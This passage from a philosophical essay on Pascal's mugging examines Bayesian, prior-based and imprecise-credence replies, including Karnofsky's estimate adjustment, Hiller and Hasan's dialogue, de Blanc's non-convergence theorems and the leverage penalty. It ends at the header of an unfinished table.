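Pascal cannot check whether the mugger can do what he says. Many people think this is the obvious reason to refuse, and unlike the replies in the previous section, it does not require remote possibilities to balance exactly. *Notes on Pascal's mugging* (Branwen, 2009) separates a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs from the further puzzle of how to handle improbable events with huge payoffs. If the mugging were entirely a problem about beliefs, Pascal could correct his beliefs, keep his wallet and go on maximising expected utility.

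How Pascal should correct his estimates depends on what is wrong with an unverifiable claim. A stranger's word may be weak evidence. A different objection is that Pascal's own estimate for the offer is mostly guesswork, and a more radical one is that he has no estimate to give.

### A stranger's word

Suppose that before the man speaks, Pascal's credence that he has magical powers is 10⁻²⁰. Perhaps one in a million beings with such powers would ever ask a passer-by for his wallet in this way, while one in ten thousand men without them would try it as a fraud. The likelihood ratio is then 10⁻⁶ divided by 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 100, and Bayes' rule gives a new credence of

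(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²⁰) ÷ [(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²⁰) + (10⁻⁴ × (1 − 10⁻²⁰))] ≈ 10⁻²².

Asking for the wallet makes the mugger's claimed powers a hundred times less credible. This figure is only illustrative, but it reflects Hiller and Hasan's argument that a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet. They conclude that the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's credence in what he says, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest.

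That follows for the claim to have powers, but not for the promise. Suppose that one in a million beings with such powers would give 10¹⁸ happy days to anyone who handed them a wallet. Half of these givers make the offer aloud and half say nothing. Suppose also that powerful liars who make the offer and break their word are as common as givers who make it aloud, so one powerful being in a million makes the request, as before. Until the man speaks, Pascal's credence that handing over his wallet would bring him 10¹⁸ days is 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻²⁶. Afterwards, his credence in the powers is 10⁻²², and half of the powerful beings who make the request keep their word, so his credence in the reward is 5 × 10⁻²³. The request has made the powers 100 times less credible but the reward 5,000 times more credible, and Pascal multiplies the stake by his credence in the reward.

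Commenters on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether the change in probability from hearing the mugger's claim matters. One doubted that a few familiar, easily spoken sentences could shift anyone's probabilities significantly, and added that a person vulnerable to the mugging could mug himself. Another gave Yudkowsky's answer that with a large enough stake, even a change of one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is enough. The first commenter replied that so small a change affects the decision only if Pascal's other probabilities already balance to within one in a googolplex. This is correct, but it doesn't help Pascal much, because if they don't balance, some other remote possibility already determined what he should do before the mugger spoke.

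If Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is 5 × 10⁻²³, he values the offer of 10¹⁸ days at 0.00005 utils and keeps his wallet. As before, though, a lower fixed credence only raises the stake the mugger has to name. Here, the mugger can offer an expected 100 utils by promising 2 × 10²⁴ days. Doubting the mugger more helps only if the doubt grows with the size of the promise, which is a separate proposal.

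If Pascal treats the mugger's word as weak evidence, stronger evidence can still persuade him. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay on estimating the value of charities, gives the example of meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but seeing his face soon overcomes them. Three of the billion-to-one feats described earlier would raise the odds on the mugger's promise from 5 × 10⁻²³ to 50,000 to 1, so Pascal would then pay and would be right to do so.

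### Estimates that are mostly error

The best-known argument that Pascal should distrust the figure itself is Holden Karnofsky's, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky wrote it for GiveWell, which rates charities, in answer to donors who favour whichever charity has the highest estimated value per dollar, however rough the estimate. Such a donor may allow a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is completely wrong and still find that 0.0001 times an enormous number is enormous. Karnofsky thinks this discount only looks cautious, and that a sensible person should compare the estimate with what she already knew about how much good actions usually do.

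His example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's score, all at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, and the second would score 4.70.

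For the value of an action there are no reviews to count, so Karnofsky uses normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, with mathematics that Dario Amodei worked out for him. Let *v* be the true value of an act. Pascal's prior, meaning his beliefs before he hears the estimate, is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the values of his acts usually spread. He then hears an estimate *x*, which is *v* plus a random error with standard deviation *e*. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of each possible value *v* is now proportional to

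exp(−*v*²/2*s*²) × exp(−(*x* − *v*)²/2*e*²).

The result is another bell curve. Its peak lies where *v*²/*s*² + (*x* − *v*)²/*e*² is smallest, which requires *v*/*s*² = (*x* − *v*)/*e*². A bell curve's peak is also its mean, so solving for *v* gives the adjusted expected value:

*x* × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²).

When the error is small, Pascal can take the estimate almost literally. When *e* equals *s* he should halve it, and when *e* is ten times *s* he should divide it by 101.

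Now let *s* be 1 util, and suppose the mugger's estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be zero or twice what he says. Karnofsky represents this by setting *e* equal to *x*. The adjusted value is then *x* ÷ (1 + *x*²), which for large promises is just under 1/*x* and shrinks as the promise grows. Karnofsky welcomes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, and a threat to harm a hundred more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3. The table compares this case with one in which the error stays at a million utils whatever the mugger promises.

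| Promise, in utils | Adjusted value if the error equals the promise | Adjusted value if the error stays at 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,000,000 |
| 10²² | 10⁻²² | 10,000,000,000 |

So the error has to grow faster than the square root of the promise, not just be large. With an error of exactly √*x*, the adjusted value approaches 1 util as the promise grows.

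If the error does equal the promise, the mugger does best by promising exactly *s*, which is worth half of *s* to Pascal, and any larger promise is worth less. When *s* is 1 util, no promise is worth the wallet. But if Pascal's ordinary acts vary by 10 utils, so that *s* is 10, a promise of ten happy days is worth 5 utils and he should pay, unless he thinks a stranger in an alley is less reliable than Karnofsky's formula assumes.

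### What the prior rules out

When an estimate's error is as large as the amount promised, the estimate is weak evidence, and equally weak at every size. An estimate of *x* is about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is *x* as if it is zero, whether *x* is ten or 10¹⁸. The estimate therefore doesn't make larger promises less believable, so the shrinkage must come from the prior.

*Bayesian Adjustment* makes this its main objection. On a bell curve, the density ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10⁻²² of the density at the centre. At 10¹⁸ standard deviations, that fraction has about 2 × 10³⁵ zeros after the decimal point, so Pascal would need to see more than 10³⁴ billion-to-one feats before he took the promise seriously. The formula leads to the same conclusion. For a promise of 10¹⁸ days to be worth even 1 util, the error must be below 10⁹, so Pascal would have to know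 the value of the offer to within one part in a billion. Evidence that made the mugger a hundred times more likely to be honest than not would fall far short. Karnofsky's bell curve gives no possibility a credence of zero, but for a promise this large, evidence would in practice be as useless as if it did.

A bell-curve prior also gives poor results in ordinary cases. The essay quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A bell curve gives a charity a chance of one in tens of thousands of being more than four standard deviations above the median, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven above. Someone who held this prior firmly would have dismissed the evidence for vaccination.

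If Pascal chooses a prior that allows more room for extreme values, he may lose his protection. The essay's simplest model concerns an imaginary product called a metawidget, which has a 0.4999 chance of being worth nothing, a 0.5 chance of being worth 1 util and a 0.0001 chance of being worth 100. An analysis that is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that metawidgets are worth 100 utils. The analysis is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. The report therefore raises the 100-util possibility's contribution to the expected value from 0.01 to about 0.04, which is still small beside the 0.5 from the 1-util possibility. But suppose the extreme value is a million utils and its prior chance is still 0.0001. It then contributes 100 before the report, and the expected value afterwards is about 400, even with the adjustment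 that was supposed to restrain Pascal.

Pascal's adjusted value depends on how quickly the prior's tail, the chance of a value of at least *X*, falls as *X* rises. If the chance is 1/√*X*, his adjusted value for a promise of *x* is about 2√*x*, even with an error as large as the promise. For 10¹⁸ days, that is two billion utils. If the chance is 1 divided by *X* to the power 1.5, his adjusted value stays close to 3 utils, the average for an act on that prior, however much the mugger promises. Evidence could still persuade him under this prior, though it would take three of the billion-to-one feats to make a value of 10¹⁸ about as likely as not.

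In a reply that *Bayesian Adjustment* quotes, Karnofsky agrees that the crucial question is whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* "falls faster than *X* rises", and says that any prior for which it doesn't will have strange and problematic implications. He has a point, since the prior with a tail of 1/√*X* has an infinite average, and Pascal would have to value every unexamined act infinitely. But a belief's awkward consequences for decisions are not evidence that it is false, and Hiller and Hasan's mugger would say that Pascal chose his prior so that he could keep his wallet.

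Karnofsky bases his sceptical prior on life experience. People have seen what their actions accomplish, so they can tell when a claim is far outside that range. The essay argues in reply that this experience is a biased sample, since nobody has watched the effects of an action for longer than a lifetime. A traveller who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can expect the first swan she sees in the southern hemisphere to be white, but she isn't entitled to odds of a million to one. Likewise, Pascal's experience of ordinary strangers gives him good reason to think this one is ordinary, but much less guidance on how to distribute probabilities among strangers who are not ordinary.

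### The mugger's number is not a measurement

Karnofsky says his analysis extends to log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Toby Ord, in a comment under the GiveWell post, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but denied that a log-normal distribution was right for the mugger. Karnofsky thought it a more reasonable approximation than Ord did. Another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, pointed out that if the logarithm has mean *u* and standard deviation *s*, the average value is e^(*u* + *s*²/2), not e^*u*, because high values raise the average more than low values reduce it. He found that large estimates still shrink if the error is big enough.

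An error proportional to the estimate has a constant size on a logarithmic scale. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, and the prior is centred on 1 util, a claim of *x* utils has an adjusted value of about 1.28√*x*. A promise of 10¹⁸ days is then worth more than a billion utils. To stop the adjusted value from growing with the claim, Pascal has to let the error on the logarithmic scale grow too, so that a claim of 10¹⁸ may be wrong by a factor of 10¹⁸.

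An error like that would be absurd in an estimate of what a mosquito net costs, but it is a good description of the mugger's claim. He chooses his number in response to the credence Pascal has just stated, and he would have chosen a bigger one if Pascal had stated a smaller credence. The number therefore carries almost no information about what he can deliver. This seems to me the strongest part of Karnofsky's case, though it establishes less than he wants. Even if Pascal ignores the number as a measurement, he still has some credence that paying the mugger will bring 10¹⁸ days, and whether he should pay still depends on how high that credence is.

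The adjustment may also be one that Pascal has already made. *Bayesian Adjustment* warns against applying a prior to an estimate that already includes one. Bostrom's Pascal multiplied the promised 10¹⁸ utils by 10⁻¹⁶, his credence after allowing for everything he knew about strangers and magic, and got 100. Shrinking the 100 because strangers are unreliable would count the same doubts twice. Any remaining error must be in the 10⁻¹⁶.

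### Planning for mistakes about one's own credence

In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that very small probabilities are hard to judge, and that mistaking 10⁻¹⁹ for 10⁻¹⁶ makes a bad bargain look good. Pascal expects to meet another mugger tomorrow, so he decides today which offers he will accept, taking into account the errors he believes he is likely to make.

The argument begins with two equally common types of mugger. Judging by appearance, the first type's promise deserves a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and the second's 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can tell them apart no better than chance, so whatever he guesses, he should plan with the average of the two credences, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger asks for Pascal's guess and promises enough days of life that handing over the wallet appears to offer a fifty per cent return.

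If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. By Pascal's present lights these are worth

5 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 1.5 × 10¹⁶ = 0.75 utils,

so he should plan to refuse, although the offer will look good when he hears it. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 utils, and Pascal should plan to accept. He is therefore to turn away the mugger who looks more honest and pay the one who looks less honest.

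Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low guess is more likely to be an underestimate. The advice to choose the mugger who seems dishonest is also less strange given how the mugger sets his offer. Both muggers deserve the same credence, since Pascal's impression of them is worthless, but the one who seems dishonest has to promise ten thousand times as much. Pascal is therefore choosing the bigger prize at the same odds. If muggers learned of this plan, they would have an incentive to look as dishonest as possible.

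Pascal objects that if his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Arnauld accepts this for the simple model. But real people can judge trustworthiness to some extent, so Pascal should adjust his credence a little when he sees the mugger, and he may adjust it by the wrong amount. In any case, the correction in the first example only halves the value of the offer, and Bostrom's mugger offered 100 utils, not 1.5.

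Arnauld therefore tries a second model, hoping for a larger correction. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement. For the tiny probabilities here, this is almost equal to the logarithm of the probability itself, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Before meeting the mugger, Pascal thinks the correct log odds follow a bell curve with mean −16 and standard deviation 2. His estimate will equal the correct figure plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation 3. According to Arnauld, if the estimate is 10⁻¹², Pascal should divide it by 225. He would then resist an offer of a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one.

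The printed figures don't follow from these parameters. Combining the prior with an estimate of −12, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives a mean of

(9 × −16 + 4 × −12) ÷ 13 = −14.77,

with a variance of (4 × 9) ÷ 13, or 2.77. The average probability is higher than 10^−14.77, for the reason Srinivasan gave. In base-10 logarithms the correction is half the variance times 2.303, which is 3.19, so the credence Pascal should use is about 10^−11.58, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹². That is more than his estimate of 10⁻¹², not 225 times less.

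| Pascal's estimate | Correction printed by Russell | Correction from the stated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | divide by about 5,000 | divide by about 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | divide by 225 | multiply by about 2.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by about 900,000 |

All three printed figures can be reproduced, to within rounding, by using 13/36 for the variance instead of 36/13. This inversion appears to be the source of the discrepancy, but the manuscript, dated August 2022, has "TODO" in place of the link to its code, so it provides no code to check this against.

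With the corrected figures, Pascal should still scale down his highest estimates and scale up his lowest, but this protects him much less. He should discount only estimates above about 10^−11.4, and he should refuse a hundredfold return only if his estimate is above roughly 1 in 300 million, which on these assumptions happens with about one mugger in fifty. If his estimate is 10^−16, as in Bostrom's dialogue, he should multiply it by about 1,500, which raises the value of the original offer from 100 utils to about 150,000.

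Arnauld notes that the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is higher than the middle figure. So if the correct credence is 10⁻¹⁵ and Pascal's estimates scatter evenly around it on a logarithmic scale, his average estimate is too high. But when Pascal meets the mugger, he knows his estimate and not the correct credence. If he estimates 10⁻¹⁵ and thinks the correct figure is equally likely to be any of the three, he should use their average, 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Uncertainty about a tiny probability therefore tends to raise the credence he should act on. Only a prior that makes high values sufficiently unlikely can lower it.

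Arnauld doesn't claim to have solved the problem, even with his own figures, because the discount is always finite and a large enough offer can overcome it. He thinks the exercise is more useful for people choosing between well-understood charities and speculative ones, where nobody is adjusting the stakes to overcome the discount.

### Declining to give a number

Pascal might reply that all these calculations assume he has a precise credence, which he hasn't granted. His evidence about the Seventh Dimension doesn't favour 10⁻¹⁶ over 10⁻¹⁹, and a number he picks under questioning may not describe any belief he holds. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* raises a related objection. On the usual view, once someone has adjusted a probability for every doubt, she should act on it like any other. The post holds that she should hesitate more when she is less certain of the reasoning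 behind an action.

Philosophers who share the worry often represent a person's state of mind by a range of credences. Two common rules for acting on such a range treat the mugging differently. The cautious rule picks the act whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. The permissive rule allows any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one credence in the range.

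Suppose Pascal's range of probabilities runs from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, so that paying for 10¹⁸ days is again worth between about −1 and 99 utils, against 0 for refusing. The cautious rule requires him to refuse, and the permissive rule lets him do either. But if the mugger promises 10³² days, paying is worth at least 99 utils at every probability in the range, and both rules require him to pay. If the lower end of the range is fixed above zero, the mugger can always promise enough days that both rules require Pascal to pay.

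Pascal could say that his range includes every positive credence up to 10⁻¹⁶, however small. Then no finite promise makes paying better throughout the range, so he may always refuse. Unfortunately, this remains true after he has seen strong evidence. Two billion-to-one feats raise the top of his range from 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.99, but the range still contains credences arbitrarily close to zero, because however many feats he sees, some starting credences were too small for those feats to make much difference. The cautious rule still requires him to refuse 10¹⁸ happy days from a man who has nearly proved his powers. The permissive rule lets him accept, but it still lets him refuse.

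The cautious rule protected Pascal from the offer, but it can make him give in to a threat. Suppose the mugger threatens a harm of 10¹⁸ utils that certainly won't happen if Pascal pays. His expected loss is 1 util if he pays and somewhere between almost nothing and 100 utils if he refuses. The rule compares the worst figure for each choice, so he has to hand over his wallet. Under the permissive rule he may refuse both the offer and the threat, but he may also give in to both, even if the mugger demands his house.

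Hájek and Jackson distinguish imprecise probabilities from undefined ones. A bolder Pascal could say that his probability for the promise is undefined, meaning that he has no credence in it, not even a range. He would then have no probability to multiply by the stake, which removes the case for paying, along with any case for refusing that depends on expected utility.

Pascal may find it hard to maintain that he has no credence in the mugger's claim. If he could choose between winning a prize if the mugger is honest and winning it if a fair coin lands heads fifty times in a row, he would surely choose the coin, which puts his credence that the mugger is honest below about 10⁻¹⁵. If he would choose the mugger over ten thousand heads in a row, his credence is above 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, and the mugger can offset odds that low by promising 10³⁰¹² days. Pascal can decline to make the second comparison, but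 the first suggests that he does have some credence, even if it is imprecise.

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, refusing to give probabilities is the last of four ways out that Pascal considers, and he finds no independent reason for it. A probability is only an assessment of how likely something is. The mugger asks what else Pascal will refuse to assess if he withholds a probability out of worry about what a man in the street might promise him afterwards, and Pascal starts to wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything. Later, when the stranger asks the mugger for the chances of the various rewards Pascal might get by turning the mugger down, the mugger also avoids giving probabilities, protesting that there are too many rewards to think of and that the question is unfair.

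In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Amodei gives a general reason for avoiding such numbers. He argues that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but explicit calculations are usually too difficult to be a reliable way of reaching it, much as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating elementary particles. Intuition and rules of thumb often do better. One of Karnofsky's own rules is to require more evidence the more someone asks of him, but this gives Pascal little help because the mugger asks only for a wallet. It is also difficult to defend any such rule as a shortcut to the highest expected value, because the mugger can point out that the shortcut gives the wrong answer in this case if the full calculation would favour paying.

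Pascal could instead assign probabilities only where people have a record of similar cases. He would still take five minutes to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, because people keep records of accidents. He would not have to assign a probability to the mugger's claim, because nobody has a record of Operators of the Seventh Dimension. But he would also not have to estimate the risk of a new drug or an untried machine, where a rough estimate is often the best guide anyone has.

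## Credences that fall as the promise grows

Bostrom's Pascal lost when he gave a single credence, 10⁻¹⁶, to any promise the mugger might make. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to going first in a simple game. One player names a number, then the other does, and the higher number wins. In a second game, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is the same game, because *m*/*n* is greater than 1 exactly when *m* is greater than *n*. Pascal goes first when he states a credence of 1/*n* and then lets the mugger name a reward of *m* utils.

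Baumann argues that Pascal's credence should fall as the promise grows. Pascal already reasoned this way about money when he doubted a promise of 20,000 livres more than one of 100, and Baumann notes that the mugger never objected. But *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, argues that magic is different from money, which can run out. If the mugger has magical powers, they could supply any number of happy days, so Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the mugger is to have them, not on how much he promises.

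This objection holds if, even after hearing the promise, Pascal has a credence of 10⁻²⁰ that the man can and will deliver any number of days he names. His credence in any promise, however large, should then be at least 10⁻²⁰, so an offer of 10²² days is worth at least 100 days in expectation. But Pascal could still refuse without ruling such a man out, because the size of the promise is itself evidence. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, and he needs a large one to overcome his victim's doubts. If huge promises come from liars much more often than from honest men with magical powers, hearing one should lower Pascal's credence that this man is honest. For that credence to fall as fast as the stakes rise, honest men would have to become ten times rarer, relative to liars, with every zero the mugger adds. Liars probably do name bigger numbers, but it is hard to see why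 the ratio should keep changing at that rate forever.

### How fast the credences have to fall

Let *p*(*n*) be Pascal's credence that he will receive *n* happy days if the mugger promises *n* and he pays. At a price of *c* utils, he refuses every offer if

*p*(*n*) < *c*/*n* for every *n*.

For the wallet, *c* is 1, so a promise of 10¹⁸ days must get a credence below 10⁻¹⁸, and a promise of 10²² days a credence below 10⁻²². A fixed credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is a hundred times too high for the first and a million times too high for the second.

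Probability theory alone doesn't guarantee this. It requires that an agent's credences in rival possibilities add up to no more than 1, but the values of *p*(*n*) aren't credences in rival possibilities. Each concerns what would happen if the mugger made a particular promise, and for a man known to be perfectly honest and powerful, *p*(*n*) would be 1 for every *n*. The limit does apply to the credences Pascal has before he hears the promise. Let *a*(*n*) be his credence, at that stage, that paying would bring him exactly *n* days.

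These matter if the mugger writes his promise down, seals it in an envelope and asks for the wallet first. The envelope is then worth

*a*(1) + 2*a*(2) + 3*a*(3) + …

and Pascal can refuse only if this sum converges, meaning that it approaches a finite total, and the total is less than 1. It isn't enough for each term to be small. If *a*(*n*) is 10⁻¹⁶/*n*², the possibility of receiving *n* days contributes only 10⁻¹⁶/*n* utils. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the envelope has infinite expected value. If *a*(*n*) is 10⁻¹⁶/*n*³, the series is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches 1.64, and the envelope is worth about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ utils.

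In the first case the total grows so slowly that Pascal would have to count promises of up to roughly e^(10¹⁶) days before it reached 1 util. But he can't stop before then if he means to count every outcome at its full probability. The problem also arises without an envelope or a mugger, because almost anything Pascal does might have consequences of unknown size.

### The mugger's Boss

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal agrees to state his credences as a function. If the mugger promises *x* days, Pascal's credence that he will deliver is

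1 ÷ [10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)].

For a promise of one day, this credence is about one in a billion. Multiplying the function by *x* gives every promise an expected value of less than a millionth of a util, so Pascal would refuse any offer.

The mugger asks what his offer is worth before he reveals the number of days. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of *n* days is 1/2ⁿ and adds up *n* ÷ [2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000)] for every *n*. Almost all of the total comes from small values of *n*, for which *n* + 1,000 is close to 1,000. Since the sum of *n*/2ⁿ is 2, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ utils. Hiller and Hasan give 1 × 10⁻⁹, but Pascal would refuse the offer at either value.

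The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever he would promise *n* days, 2ⁿ others like him will silently promise the same. Each term of Pascal's sum is now 2ⁿ times larger, which cancels the 2ⁿ in the denominator and leaves *n* ÷ [10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000)]. As *n* grows, these terms approach a millionth of a util instead of zero, so the sum grows without bound and passes 1 util after about a million terms. Pascal says the story about the others is crazy and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁸, but the sum still passes 1 util after about 10²⁴ terms.

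Pascal has faced a similar offer before, in the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the player receives 2ⁿ rubles if *n* heads came first. Each extra head halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible run of heads adds the same amount to the expected winnings, which are infinite. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal paid a million rubles to play and won four. The mugger points out that his own offer is harder to avoid, since he needs no coin and can leave the offer open permanently. But Pascal notices that he is better placed against the mugger in one respect, because he can reconsider his credences about him, whereas the coin fixes the odds in St Petersburg.

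He changes his function to

1 ÷ [10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)].

Even with all the silent promisers included, the sum is now about 5.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ after Pascal divides by 10¹⁶ for his doubts about them. (Hiller and Hasan print 1 × 10⁻²⁵, another slip that doesn't affect the decision.) The mugger concedes that the mathematics works but calls the change ad hoc, because Pascal was content with the first function until it would have cost him money. He adds that the Boss may have even larger arrangements in mind.

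He sums up his position as a "quadrilemma". If his credence has a floor above zero, the mugger can promise enough to give paying the higher expected value. If it falls only as fast as the promises grow, he faces something like the St Petersburg game. If it falls faster, and he steepens the fall whenever the mugger thinks of something new, his beliefs are ad hoc. His last option is to refuse to state a credence.

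The Boss's trick is weaker evidence that Pascal's reasoning is ad hoc than the dialogue suggests. When Pascal gave one credence of 10⁻¹⁸ to the silent promisers, he repeated the mistake that Baumann diagnosed, because he used the same figure for any number of them. A promise of 100 days would require about 10³⁰ silent promisers, far more than a promise of ten days would, so he should have doubted it more. If he had applied his original function to the total number of days everyone offered, the sum would have stayed below a millionth of a util. Pascal therefore didn't need a new function to deal with the Boss, though he still needs a reason for his original one.

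### Stories that are short but enormous

Pascal might look for that reason in a general theory of how to assign credences before seeing evidence. The best-known candidate penalises complexity. It halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every bit (a one or a zero) in the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff developed this approach in the 1960s, and it makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

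Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that, under this penalty, a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to one to reach even odds. The mugger's story is more complicated than it sounds. If it takes more than 332 bits to write out as a program, its prior probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which reduces the expected value of a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives to less than one life.

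Penalizing a story for its complexity doesn't lower its credence enough to cancel a stake of a googolplex, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The story would have to take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe, but a short program can specify the number. The penalty depends on how hard a number is to describe, not how big it is. An arbitrary 18-digit number takes about 60 bits because there are about 10¹⁸ of them, so the penalty roughly matches its size. But 10¹⁸ itself has a much shorter description, so on this measure a promise of 10¹⁸ days is more credible than a promise of 628,311,907,455,120,386 days, although the second is smaller.

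For this reason Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's version of the mugging understates the problem. He would put the chance that a stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, so an offer of 10¹⁸ days doesn't trouble him. He also thinks ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, with its 10⁸⁰ or so atoms, cause no difficulty. The problem arises when someone describes a number by repeated exponentiation, and it then affects every decision. When an agent uses this prior to predict what it will see, no probability exceeds 1, so each hypothesis contributes at most its own weight and the total converges. Utility has no such upper limit, so longer programs can contribute more to an expected-utility sum than shorter ones, even though their weights are smaller.

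### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that a steeper complexity penalty won't solve this, even if Pascal divides a hypothesis's probability by a thousand, or by a googolplex, for every bit of complexity.

In his model, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The input represents what the agent does, and the output represents what happens. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has two main assumptions.

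The first assumption is that every computable function that fits the agent's observations gets a credence above zero, and that a single program can compute a positive lower bound on each credence from the function's place in a standard list of programs. The credences themselves need not be computable. Halving the credence for every bit of program length satisfies this assumption, and so does dividing it by a googolplex for every bit.

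The second is that the absolute value of the utility is always at least as great as some unbounded function that a program can compute. Any unbounded computable utility function meets this condition.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined because the sum that defines it does not converge. For a computable utility function, the sums converge if and only if the function is bounded.

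The proof relies on how fast the outputs of short programs can grow. Let B(*x*) be the largest output among the first *x* programs in a list of all programs, when each is run on the new input, ignoring those that never finish. No computable function can stay above B forever. Suppose one did, and call it F. Then there would be a program that finds its own place *p* in the list and outputs F(*p*). Since that program is among the first *p*, B(*p*) must be at least F(*p*), which contradicts the assumption that F stays above B. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which outgrow every computable function.

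Next, for each program that produces a large number, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and gives the new input a utility of at least that size, positive or negative. The construction is mechanical, so another program can compute a lower bound on each hypothesis's credence, and therefore an upper bound on 1 divided by that credence. Because B exceeds this upper bound infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses have a credence multiplied by a utility of at least 1 in size, so the sum of these products can't converge.

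de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment again and again, choosing an action and receiving a perception each time. Agents such as AIXI, a theoretical design for an artificial intelligence, choose among policies for this kind of interaction. If utility has no computable upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no way to compare policies by expected utility, so it can't even conclude that it should pay the mugger.

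De Blanc's second paper assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if someone cared about her perceptions of her family and not about her family. He calls this assumption philosophically questionable. It is a serious restriction for Yudkowsky's mugging, where the victims are strangers in a simulation, but less serious for Bostrom's, where Pascal wants happy days for himself and presumably expects to notice them.

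De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the result. Utility might depend on more than perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, though that alone doesn't make the sums converge. Utility might also be uncomputable. If an agent valued a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but every policy would have finite expected utility. However, this is not a plausible account of what anyone wants. The agent might exclude some computable environments, but then it would give zero credence to things that could be true. Finally, the agent's utility function might be bounded.

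### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another kind of prior in an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Other readers had proposed a low prior probability for situations in which many people suffer. Hanson thought it might be more promising to assume that such situations have little to do with what a random stranger says he can bring about. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty, which makes the prior probability that one agent can affect *n* people inversely proportional to *n*.

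A counting argument supports the penalty. In a world where one person's choice decides the fate of 10¹⁸ others, only a few people can be in that position, so someone picked at random has a few chances in 10¹⁸ of being one of them. *Pascal's Muggle* gives a more careful version. If up to ten people can share the responsibility for any event, and up to ten such decisions can shape any life, then a random agent's chance of being responsible for the fates of *X* people is at most 100/*X*. The argument isn't about muggers, so it gives the penalty the independent motivation that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal couldn't supply.

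Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal alone, so counting people gives Pascal no reason to lower his credence as the offer grows. He would have to count days instead. In a life of 10¹⁸ happy days, only one is the day on which he decides whether to have the rest. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he restates the argument in terms of points in a causal network instead of agents.

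Suppose, for simplicity, that the prior credence is exactly 1/*n* and that the mugger presents evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L*. While the credence remains small, Bayes' rule makes it about *L*/*n*, so the expected stake is

*L*/*n* × *n* = *L*.

The number the mugger names no longer affects the expected value of his offer, which he can improve only by providing evidence. The amount of evidence he needs to make Pascal believe him still depends on the number.

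| Stake | Prior credence | Evidence needed for even odds | Billion-to-one feats needed |
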